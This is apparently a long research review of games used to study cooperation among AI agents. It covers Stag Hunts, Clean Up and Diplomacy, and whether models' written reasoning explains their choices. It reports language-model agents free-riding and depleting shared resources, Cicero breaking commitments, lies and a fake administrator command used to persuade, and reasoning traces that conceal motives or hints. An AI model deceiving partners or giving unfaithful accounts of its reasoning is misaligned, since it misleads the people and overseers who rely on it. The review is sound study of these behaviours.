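This approach shows the strengths of each game, but the marks are hard to add up because there is no rule for how many ambers are worth a red. The target can also vary. In one of the wargames that Goodman and colleagues considered, a player makes about 100,000 decisions, and in another only a few, so whether a test game matches "wargames" in this respect depends on which wargame is meant.

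They also chose features that affect how difficult a game is for an AI (or a human) to play. A green mark is therefore evidence that a method that works in StarCraft might work in a wargame. But none of the 14 features measures the mix of private and common interest, so a green mark is not evidence that players in the two games have the same reasons to cooperate.

### Who writes the list

Everyone who wrote these lists had a purpose, and often a game to promote. Skaggs and colleagues found that existing games usually didn't meet their requirements, then presented one that did. Pant and Yu compare their package, Coopetition-Gym, with five others on four properties, including continuous actions and validated case studies. Only Coopetition-Gym has all four, and Melting Pot has none. If the required properties were movement, territory and partial vision, Melting Pot would do well and Coopetition-Gym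 badly.

Power asymmetry and common threats are plainly important in real politics, and a designer who states requirements gives critics something definite to dispute. But the fact that a game meets its designer's own list is weak evidence that it represents real dilemmas faithfully. None of the six properties behind the Junior High Game concerns promises or bargaining, which were central to Mukobi and colleagues' criteria for Welfare Diplomacy. Goodman and colleagues treated their list as unfinished and named three more features they had thought of too late to use, including the complexity of the rules.

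The procedure would be stronger if people who study the real situation wrote the list before anyone designed the game. Pant and Yu come closest to this because they drew their four mechanisms from decades of research on alliances between firms, although Pant and Yu still chose which ones to include.

### Having a property in the right degree

A game can also have a required property to such a small degree that it makes little practical difference. Skaggs and colleagues require the multiplier for gifts to be above 1, so that trade creates value. At their value of 1.3, mutual giving leaves two players with 106 each instead of the 99 they get by keeping. At 1.01, it would leave them with 100.2. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma and have every property on the list, but players would have very little to gain from trusting each other.

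Scalability is another example. The rules work for any number of players, but the experiments used about ten. Each player receives two tokens per player in the game, so a human in a 100-player game would have to divide 200 tokens among 100 players every round.

Non-convergence depends on the players as well as the rules. The game's designers wanted play to never stop changing, but the agents that learned to keep every token settled into a fixed routine.

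"Conflicting interests" is the vaguest item on the list and the one that matters most for social dilemmas. In the two-player round, a player who gives instead of keeping loses 19 points whether the other player gives or keeps, so greed and fear are equal. They stay equal whatever the multipliers are, because both are always 0.2 × the multiplier for keeping × the player's popularity. A single round of giving and keeping therefore cannot represent two states that arm only out of fear. Repeated play may bring the game closer to that case, because players can then base their gifts on what others do.

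Building agents that play a game the way people do also does not show that the game resembles a human society. Skaggs and Crandall (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, fitted CAB agents to records of human play, drawing on 66 games. A statistical test over 11 measures, such as inequality and reciprocity, could not distinguish societies of the best agents from the humans in 15 of those games that the researchers had held back. Eight experienced players then tried to identify which opponents were human and were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence, from a small sample, that the agents resemble people playing the Junior High Game. Skaggs and Crandall acknowledge that the value of their results depends partly on whether the game resembles a human society.

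### What the equations decide in advance

The last risk is that the designer writes the conclusion into the rules. Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, report that cooperation and aggression can persist side by side in the Junior High Game, as they do among countries and firms. They let strategies compete in simulated populations at three levels of information:

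- When players could react only to the society's overall behaviour, the strategy of keeping every token took over.
- When players could remember how each individual had treated them, players who returned favours prospered, but "parasites" that attacked the weak still made up 30–40% of the population.
- When players could also see how others treated each other, cooperation became normal, with occasional exploitation of weaker players.

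The underlying rules were the same each time, so they did not determine the outcome by themselves. A two-player game with a single payoff table could not have produced this finding about information.

The finding that aggression persists is less certain, because the researchers chose which strategies would compete, and mixed societies without parasites evolved toward cooperation. The multiplier for attacks also matters. At 1.6, attacking a giver is the quickest way to become popular. If it were 0.9, a player who attacked a giver would end the two-player round with 124 points, one fewer than by keeping. Attacks might still benefit the player in the long run by weakening a rival, but they would no longer have an immediate advantage over keeping.

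The same multiplier affects how hard it is to punish an aggressor. In the Junior High Game, a player at 100 who puts all its tokens into attacking an undefended aggressor ends the round with 112, more than the 106 it would get from mutual giving. If the aggressor is at 138 and defends itself by keeping all its tokens, two such punishers would end with about 90 each. Punishment can therefore leave the punisher better or worse off depending on the aggressor's defence, and a designer could shift that balance by changing the multiplier.

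Rerunning the simulations with multipliers from, say, 0.8 to 2 would show where the parasites disappear, and so how much the result depends on this value. If they survive only near 1.6, the conclusion about aggression depends on a number that Skaggs and colleagues set by hand, whereas survival across most of the range would mean that the choice of 1.6 matters little.

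## Whether added detail changes the dilemma

Anyone can read the payoffs of a matrix game from its table, and a patient reader can work out a round of the Junior High Game by hand. In a game with a map and hundreds of moves, nobody can tell from the rules how much cooperative or selfish play would earn. The added detail may have removed the players' reason to defect or given them a new one, so researchers have to estimate the payoffs by having agents play.

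### Measuring a payoff matrix from play

Leibo and colleagues introduced this test for sequential social dilemmas in 2017, building on an older technique called empirical game-theoretic analysis. It has four steps:

1. Obtain cooperative and defecting policies. For Gathering, the researchers trained some agents where apples were plentiful and a hit removed a player only briefly. These agents seldom fired, so they served as cooperators. Agents that learned with scarce apples and long removals fired often and served as defectors.
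2. Play every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
3. Repeat the games until the average returns settle. The averages are R, P, T and S.
4. Check whether the four numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma and, if so, whether the players have greed, fear or both.

The researchers did this for many versions of Gathering, with different apple supplies and removal times. Most of the versions that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The fear is less obvious than the greed. Two players who keep shooting each other take turns being out of the game, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a player that never shoots back gets no time alone with them.

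### The small Civilization Game

*Escaping the State of Nature*, William Long's 2019 undergraduate thesis, applies the method to a "Civilization Game" that is far simpler than the video game. Up to four players move around a small grid and claim the squares they cross. On its turn, a player earns 1 point for each square it owns. A player that enters another player's square earns 10 more points, and the owner loses 25. Long wanted to model Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people without a government attack one another out of distrust.

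Suppose two players own four squares each and choose once between farming and invading. Ignoring the square that changes hands, the rules give this matrix:

| | Other farms | Other invades |
|---|---|---|
| **Farm** | 4, 4 | −21, 14 |
| **Invade** | 14, −21 | −11, −11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Long's measurements, from 100,000 steps of play, look quite different:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
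|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.459, 0.459 | 0.426, 0.446 |
| **Defect** | 0.446, 0.426 | 0.455, 0.455 |

Greed is now 0.446 − 0.459 = −0.013 and fear is 0.455 − 0.426 = 0.029, so the game is a Stag Hunt. A player that exploits a cooperator does worse in the long run than one that cooperates with it.

Playing over time may not be what removed the greed, because Long had also changed the rules. His cooperative agents learned in a version where players could vote to stop moving and submit to a "Sovereign", which paid them a bonus for doing so. The vote and the bonus were still in place when he measured the payoffs, so the matrix describes a game with a government and doesn't show what the state of nature would have looked like without one.

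The differences are also tiny. Mutual cooperation beat mutual defection by 0.004, less than 1%. When Long repeated the measurement 15 times under the same rules, two-thirds of the runs came out as Stag Hunts and about a third showed some greed.

### Two policies out of many

The method's main assumption is that players either cooperate or defect. Long counted fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves as cooperation and more than 15 as defection. But players can also retaliate, take turns, or cooperate until the game is nearly over, and the dilemma a researcher finds can depend on which policies they choose.

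The repeated prisoner's dilemma from CoopEval, with its 80% chance of another round, shows how added detail can change the dilemma. Two constant cooperators expect 10 points each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. If the constant cooperator is replaced with a player that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, that player gets 0 in the first round against a defector and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The defector expects 3 + 4 = 7.

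| Cooperative policy | R | P | T | S | Measured game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Copy the partner | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | Stag Hunt |

The rules are identical in both rows, so a measured matrix depends on the chosen policies as well as the game. A researcher who tries only one cooperative policy can't know whether another would give a different result. The formal definition is also lenient here, because its conditions must hold from only one state, which players may seldom reach.

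The agents' skill also affects the measured payoffs. Leibo and colleagues trained cooperators where resources were plentiful, then used them to measure payoffs in harsher versions of the game as well. If such an agent does badly against a defector, cooperation may be risky in that version, or the agent may just never have learned to dodge.

### The same matrix with different behaviour

An accurate matrix can still leave out what determines how agents behave. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues' other game, two wolves chase a prey. When either catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. Some versions of Wolfpack were Chicken or Stag Hunt, but others were prisoner's dilemmas, like Gathering. Anyone who studied only the matrices would expect agents to behave the same way in those versions as in Gathering.

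When the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. They attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. The larger networks could learn the harder behaviour, which was selfish in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack. Changing the four payoffs would not reproduce this effect.

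Caring more about later rewards favours cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in both of these games, agents that gave later rewards more weight defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this is because shooting a rival brings extra apples only later. The exception was when apples grew back faster than one player could pick them, which left no reason to shoot.

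### How much trust a Stag Hunt needs

Two Stag Hunts can also differ in how risky it is to cooperate. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters who catch it together, a lone hunter gets nothing, and foraging for plants always pays 3:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Forage** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other player is equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting yields 2 on average and foraging yields 3. Game theorists call mutual foraging the *risk-dominant* equilibrium because foraging is the better choice for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Mutual hunting is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium because both players get more than they would if both foraged.

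In any Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the partner cooperates is above

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In this example the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. Mutual defection is risk-dominant when the threshold is above 50%, and mutual cooperation when it is below. For Long's measured matrix the threshold is 0.029/0.042, about 69%, so players would need a good deal of trust to cooperate.

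### A Stag Hunt on a grid

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir and colleagues (2024) kept the rewards of a Stag Hunt fixed and varied the environment. Two agents move on a 5 × 5 grid with a stag and two plants. If they reach the stag's square together, each gets 25 points. An agent that gets there alone loses 1, and one that reaches a plant gets 2. The game ends when both have received a reward.

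The researchers made eight variants of the game by fixing or randomising where the agents started, fixing or randomising where the stag started, and having the stag either walk towards the nearest agent or wander at random. They trained a pair of agents five times in each variant, for about four million steps each time. Two agents that always hunted would earn 50 points between them, compared with 4 for two that always foraged.

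| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Towards agents | Mostly hunting |
| Random | Fixed | Towards agents | Mostly hunting |
| Fixed | Random | Towards agents | Mostly hunting |
| Random | Random | Towards agents | Mostly hunting |
| Fixed | Random | At random | Mostly hunting |
| Fixed | Fixed | At random | Foraging |
| Random | Fixed | At random | Foraging |
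| Random | Random | At random | Foraging |

Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the worse equilibrium, but the table supports a narrower claim, that the kind of randomness mattered more than the amount. The agents learned to hunt in two variants with two random features but failed to in a variant with only one. All three failures involved a wandering stag, although the agents still learned to hunt in one variant where the stag wandered and started on a random square.

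The researchers also call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by the usual test it isn't. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1, hunting is the better choice if the partner has more than a 3/26 chance of hunting, or about 12%. They measured payoff matrices for the three failed variants using Leibo and colleagues' method, and the thresholds for those variants are low too. The table shows the first player's payoffs and names each variant by its random features.

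| Random features | R | P | T | S | Trust needed to hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 10% |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.76 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 14% |
| All three | 8.38 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 0.42 | 19% |

All three are Stag Hunts in which a player should hunt even with a fairly unreliable partner, so caution about the partner is a poor explanation for why the agents ended up foraging.

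### Were the incentives worse, or was learning harder?

A likelier explanation is that the agents rarely discovered hunting. They began by moving at random. Two such agents will often bump into plants but seldom land on a wandering stag at the same moment. Each soon learns to forage. By then its partner almost never hunts, so neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone.

Yasir and colleagues found that tuning the learning settings and training for 12,000 rounds instead of 1,000 made no difference. A practice period did help, during which foraging earned no points and agents lost half a point with every step. When the researchers then restored the original rewards, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than 4 points. Hunting was therefore possible under the original rewards, and agents that already knew how to hunt didn't stop.

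In the most informative check, reported in an appendix, the researchers trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. This controller has no partner to distrust or exploit, so it faces no social dilemma, yet it failed in the same three variants. The comparison isn't perfect, because the controller has to choose among 25 pairs of moves instead of 5 single ones, and its results varied a lot between runs even in the simplest variant. Still, the matching failures suggest that the wandering stag made hunting hard to learn whether or not the agents had separate interests.

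Other controls would separate the two explanations more clearly. A researcher could pair a learning agent with a scripted partner that always hunts. If the agent still forages, it lacks the skill. The same kind of agent could also play an ordinary matrix game with the payoffs measured on the grid. If it learns to hunt there, the payoffs didn't stop it from hunting on the grid.

But the incentives did change in one sense. The stag was worth 25 points throughout, but two "cooperative" agents earned about 15 each in one of the failed variants and only about 8 in the most random one. Even these agents often failed to catch the stag together. The value of cooperation to an agent depends on how well it and its partner can cooperate, so the measured payoff matrix combines the designer's rewards with the players' skill. The competence confound therefore affects the payoffs too.

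### What space and time add to a shared resource

So far, added detail has mostly made cooperation harder, but it can also give players new ways to cooperate. Hertz and colleagues review research on people and agents who share natural resources. They discuss Clean Up, a grid world where apples grow only if somebody keeps cleaning a river on the far side of the map. A payoff matrix can reduce this to two choices, clean or eat.

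In a game with a map and a clock, players can organise the work in several ways. If they all eat until the apples run out and then all go to clean, the result is fair but wasteful. If some always clean and the others always eat, nobody loses time walking, but the cleaners get little. Players can also clean at staggered times, which is fair and wastes less. Hertz and colleagues argue that matrix games can't capture such arrangements because everyone chooses at the same moment. That is a little too strong, since players in a repeated matrix game can also alternate. But the matrix leaves out the walk to the river, which is why timing matters.

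The walk can even mean that the game no longer meets the standard definition of a social dilemma. Suppose two players who each split the day between cleaning and eating get only 3 apples apiece, because they spend so long walking. If one cleans all day while the other eats, the cleaner gets 0 and the eater gets 8. By taking turns, each would average 4 a day, so the condition 2R > T + S fails. Each player would still rather leave the cleaning to the other, so the conflict between private and common interest remains.

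Adding space to a game can change the dilemma because players may be able to keep others out. Suppose an apple left on the tree leads to two apples later. If five players share the orchard equally, a player who waits can expect 0.4 of an apple, so they should eat now. A player who controls the patch gets both apples and should wait. Hertz and colleagues describe a simulation in which agents learned to drive rivals away with a beam and then harvested their own patches more sustainably, though the outcome was less equal. When people in experiments could talk but not punish one another, they divided the area into equal regions. A rule about who may enter a patch can therefore remove the temptation to overharvest without changing the value of an apple.

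### Language models and hidden rules

The agents in these experiments started with randomly initialized neural networks and had to learn even that apples were worth eating. Language models can read the rules and reason about them from the first move, so a finding about what small networks discover by trial and error may not apply to them.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two grid worlds whose maps and rules vary. In OpenCleanup, a version of Clean Up, agents must work out which two tools, used in which order, remove each kind of waste. In OpenHarvest, they share an orchard and must discover how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and speed of regrowth. Each game has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules.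 They keep notes between trials but can't send messages.

The hidden rules can change how severe the dilemma is. For each colour of apple, OpenHarvest draws the most valuable stage of ripeness and the fastest-regrowing stage independently at random. There is a one in three chance that they are the same, so that a player that picks the most valuable apples also does the least damage. When the stages differ, the player's private interest conflicts more with the group's.

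Guo and colleagues define a dilemma for any number of players by comparing what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperators changes. Everyone must do better if all cooperate than if all defect, and a player must earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. They leave out the condition about taking turns. They report checking that both games qualify, but checking by play could cover only a small sample of the possible rules. They tested the models on only three configurations of each game.

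In teams of five copies of the same model, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents over the five trials for nearly every model. Guo and colleagues measured this by the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. If all five agents clean equally, the score is 5. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the score is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5.

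A lower score could mean sensible specialisation, so the researchers also measured total cleaning. Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and earnings high. GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding. This is unlikely to be because they didn't know how to use the tools, since agents learned nearly all their recipes in the first two trials. But more of the small Qwen3.5-4B's agents cleaned over time, apparently because they mastered the tools late, so their early failure to clean is weak evidence that they were unwilling.

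No team kept the orchard in OpenHarvest alive for a whole trial, even though the agents were told explicitly that a patch picked bare would never grow back. Opus 5.5 preserved the orchard longest, but after the second trial its agents increasingly concluded that holding back didn't benefit them because others would take the apples anyway.

The researchers then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Opus 5.5's own, but Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard disappeared as fast as it did for the weaker models.

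In both games, private gain conflicts with the common good, but the games differ greatly in what a lone cooperator can achieve. If one player cleans the river, it stays useful for a while even if nobody else helps, whereas if one player leaves an apple, the others can eat it. A model that seems generous in one game and greedy in the other may therefore have the same disposition in both.

These results don't show how much the hidden rules contributed to the failures, because the main comparisons are between models and every team had to discover the rules. Guo and colleagues mention GovSim, an earlier simulation in which groups of language models also often used up a shared resource, so agents can fail in this way without working out the colours and ripeness of apples. Testing a version of OpenHarvest with all the rules in the prompt would show whether uncertainty makes the problem worse. The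 instructions also told each agent that only its own score counted. Telling all five to maximise the team's total would serve the same purpose as Yasir and colleagues' single controller. If the agents still stripped the orchard, selfish incentives could not be the whole explanation.

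## Whether researchers can explain what the agents did

Researchers use "explanation" to mean three things. It can be the reason an agent gives, as when Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow in OpenHarvest and noted that other agents would take them. It can also be a derivation of the best move from the rules, or a description of the agent's policy based on what it does in many situations and what changes its behaviour.

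Researchers can derive the best move only in a game small enough to solve. The derivation shows which move would be good, but an agent may choose that move for some other reason. In a larger game, researchers can still describe an agent's policy if they can run the agent repeatedly from the same position. Agents can state their reasons in a game of any size, but those reasons may be incomplete or false.

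### Explaining a move by simulating its effects

In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues describe policies by simulation. They wanted to show people how a move affects every player, which players have reason to cooperate, and what the move signals to the others. They chose three very different games, each with a different kind of agent:

- **No-press Diplomacy** supplied a complex game without conversation. A neural network played it.
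- **Communicate Out of Prison (COP)** supplied free conversation in a strategically simple game. Three robbery suspects exchange private messages, then each announces whether each of the others is guilty. GPT-4 played all three, as a con artist, a politician and a trusting "simple person".
- **A simplified Risk**, in which players reinforce and attack but don't trade cards, broadened the evaluation. Its agents followed handwritten rules.

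The explanations come from three methods:

- *Strategy-based utility explanation* fixes the move in question and simulates the next turn many times, with the other players following their usual policies. It then averages each player's estimated prospects. A move that lowers Italy's average and raises Turkey's is hostile to Italy and friendly to Turkey.
- *Probable actions* reports what each of the other players does most often in those simulations.
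- *Shared interests correlation analysis* lets every player follow its usual policy and correlates their results. If Austria and Turkey tend to do well in the same simulations, the situation probably favours cooperation between them.

In Diplomacy, a neural network estimates the players' prospects, much as CivBench's model estimates players' chances of winning. In COP, the researchers simulate the rest of the conversation. They compare two messages the politician might send to the simple person, and the table shows the expected years in prison for each.

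| Message | Con artist | Simple person | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| Hostile | 0 | 18 | 14 |

The friendly message helps its sender and its recipient, and hurts the con artist. A reader can see this without knowing how GPT-4 works inside.

The methods can also give misleading results. GPT-4 rarely writes the same message twice, so the researchers couldn't identify its most common message by counting. Instead, they had it choose the most likely next word every time, and in one case this produced an ending that never occurred in ordinary play. The correlations also need careful interpretation, since two players may do badly in the same games only because a third sometimes attacks both.

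Two human players named the friendliest and most hostile powers in 30 Diplomacy positions as a check on the correlations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored 0.74 against the stronger player's list of enemies. Random rankings scored 0.55, and ranking powers by supply centres scored 0.63. The method agreed with the two players about as well as they agreed with each other.

### What the tests with people found

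Orner and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people. For Diplomacy, they analysed answers from 23 people who knew the rules. Each person saw three positions and chose between two strategies for each one, before and after reading an explanation. The table shows how many changed their answers in the direction the researchers expected.

| Explanation | More willing to choose the better strategy | Less willing to choose the worse one | Rated their own understanding of friends and enemies higher |
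|---|---|---|---|
| Probable actions | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Utilities and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three methods | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the 23%. Participants also rated the combined explanation highest on every quality except simplicity.

The COP study analysed answers from 33 graduate students in computer science and left out the probable actions. After reading the explanation, participants moved towards the better message in 73% of cases and towards the method's estimate of which agent was friendlier in 59%. They rated their own understanding higher in only 30% of answers. The researchers excluded five people who said they didn't understand the explanations, which probably made the results look better.

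In both studies, the "better" choice was the one with the higher payoff in the researchers' simulations, and participants saw those same estimates in the explanations. The results therefore show that people could follow the explanations and found them convincing. A harder test would be to have people predict what the agent would do in a new position.

COP also shows that a game's solution can leave much of the agents' behavior unexplained. Declaring both other players guilty never does worse than any other announcement, and sometimes does better. The con artist did this in 31 of 40 games and still received 660 years in prison, compared with 140 for the politician and 120 for the simple person. Those two had usually agreed during the conversation to blame the con artist and spare each other. The solution covers only the final announcements, so it can't explain how that alliance formed.

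GPT-4 and the Diplomacy network, which dates from 2020, are now old, so we can learn little from these results about how current models play. The methods don't depend on the type of agent, so researchers could apply them to newer models, but they would need to run many simulations.

### What Cicero's victories left out

When Meta's Cicero succeeded at Diplomacy, many observers concluded that it had mastered negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested that conclusion by comparing what players said with what they did.

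Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from earlier human games into a notation that records who intends to do what. About half contained no plan for the game, and the researchers used the rest to help train a program that extracts planned moves from new messages. For each player in each turn, they then recorded the orders the player planned before talking, the moves it discussed, and its final orders. Cicero stores its plans internally, and the human players entered theirs before negotiating.

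Suppose Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany then moves to Sweden, the researchers count that as successful persuasion by England. If Germany attacks Norway instead, they count that as a broken commitment.

In 24 games with two to four people each, Cicero won 20. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, in every country. Yet its record in conversation was much weaker:

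| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

A separate experiment suggests why Cicero could win without persuading many people. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In some games they replaced the messages with random ones from old games. The best form of real communication gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more. Cicero's tactics were evidently enough to win, at least against copies of itself, so its victories are weak evidence of skill at cooperation or persuasion.

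The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39 broken commitments, but experts agreed with only 20, and it missed another eight. It checks only specific moves, so it misses false promises of an alliance, and it can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. The program was right about persuasion 81% of the time, although a player who adopted a suggestion might have changed its plans anyway.

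Human impressions could not replace these records. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, even though the program detected fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by people. Newer systems may be better at persuasion than Cicero was.

### Newer work on negotiating language models

Researchers have since found ways to run controlled experiments inside rich games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduces Critical State Analysis, in which researchers save one position, change something, and replay that phase 30 to 120 times. This takes about one-eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games.

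One such experiment began with every other power treating Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had to win them over by a prescribed method, and each method was tried 20 times. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, but shifted allegiances more than twice as far. Because the position stayed the same, the method of persuasion probably caused these differences. But Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so the differences may be specific to that model.

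The same researchers compared games with and without messages. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2 when players could talk, a difference that could easily be chance, but 3.1 points more when they couldn't. The researchers suggest that friendships made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. Alternatively, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking, and comparing total scores can't distinguish these explanations.

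Other projects describe negotiations in more detail. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses a model to label each statement, for instance as an apology or as information about another player. *Age of LLM* (2026) compares messages with actions in a two-player war game with hidden information. Players announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of their silo construction. This might indicate concealment, but *Age of LLM* cautions that players may have forgotten to mention the silos.

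### The case for reading the agent's reasons

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers who can read that reasoning might not need to infer motives from behavior, and could then explain what the agents did even in large, complex games.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) takes this approach to a task in which agents lose nothing by helping others. It analyses 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs and concludes that several models chose not to cooperate. OpenAI's o3, for example, used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote about withholding help but still did badly, which the paper attributes to incompetence. If the thoughts are accurate, they make it much easier to tell unwillingness to cooperate from incompetence. The paper concedes that the thoughts may be rationalisations, but argues that the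 consistent patterns across runs are still meaningful.

Researchers can also use a model to classify the reasons agents give. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a judge model to check each piece of reasoning for 17 kinds of justification, such as maximising everyone's combined payoff or following a social norm. This can show which justifications a model writes most often, but researchers need another test to find out whether those justifications affected its choices.

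### Does the reasoning show what drove the choice?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can persuade readers without reflecting how the model decided. It suggests testing a statement in the reasoning by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on that statement.

Earlier experiments often found gaps between the reasoning a model wrote and what influenced its answer. According to the review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a hint in a question acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. The paper argues that the difficulty of a task affects how much the written reasoning matters, so results from simple questions may not carry over to a hard game.

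Written reasoning affects how agents play. *The Memory Curse* (2026) ran social dilemmas with the reasoning removed. In one, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 0.7% of the time when it saw two past rounds, 99.3% when it saw three, and never when it saw five. The paper contrasts this instability with play that includes reasoning. But an effect on play doesn't show that the written reasons correctly explain the agents' choices.

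*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model as it played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. The researchers stopped the model after each sentence of reasoning to ask what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how the model's later predictions changed.

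Reasoning raised the rate at which the model correctly identified an opponent that always cooperated from 1.7% to 87.8%. But it hurt against tit-for-tat, an opponent that copies the model's last move. The average probability of cooperating, which was the best choice, fell from 71% to 35%. In nearly 95% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier and abandoned it. A researcher who saw only the defections might have attributed them to greed.

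The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find words it was inclined to produce. Words about exploitation appeared in the activations but not in the written reasoning in 73.9% of rounds, and words about punishment did so in 70.6%. The researchers call the written reasoning a "partial account". They did not test whether removing these hidden concepts changed the moves, so the concepts may not have had any effect. The researchers still did not have a complete explanation of the moves, even though the game allowed only two.

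### Changing the incentives and comparing the reasons

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested three newer models by changing their situation. Each model chose between packages of tasks that paid credits to itself and another model. It lost 10 credits each round, and a negative balance meant shutdown.

A model that gives credits away may care about the other model or expect something in return. To separate these motives, the researchers told some models that future partners would see their choices. This makes generosity more useful to a selfish model but shouldn't change how much a model cares about its partner.

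GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation mattered. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner whether or not its choices were public, so reputation probably explains little of its behaviour. The two models can therefore make the same generous choice for different reasons.

Sol also responded to a change of wording. It often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, so the two partners should have been equally useful to it. The researchers infer that Sol acted as if it cared more about a partner that seemed closer to itself.

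The researchers then checked how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the matching motive. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change usually came from such responses. But when assigning tasks, GLM also treated a partner differently if it spent its credits on video games, and the reason wasn't clear from GLM's reasoning. For Sol, the available text barely reflected several of the changes. Fable's text was more informative, but it also didn't reflect some changes.

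The comparison is less conclusive for Sol and Fable because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. A motive missing from the summary may have been in the full text. Either way, a researcher who sees only the summary has an incomplete explanation.

### Small games or good records

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which supports the explanation that the names misled it. Such an investigation usually involves 5 to 15 edits and costs $1 to $2.

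In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, an AI investigator predicted the effects of edits no better with any of three activation-reading tools than it did from the transcript alone. They studied ordinary conversations and didn't test the tool that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, but the result is still a reason not to assume that looking inside a model will make up for missing experiments.

Good records also need controlled comparisons. When GPT-4 chose between two messages in COP without an explanation, it picked whichever came first in 291 of 300 trials. The COP researchers found this by presenting each pair in both orders. Someone reading a single choice could easily have missed it, even with a sensible justification.

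Researchers can explain an agent's conduct even in a large game. The Diplomacy experiments show that they can save a position, change one message or instruction, and measure the effect, without solving the game or trusting the agent's account of itself.

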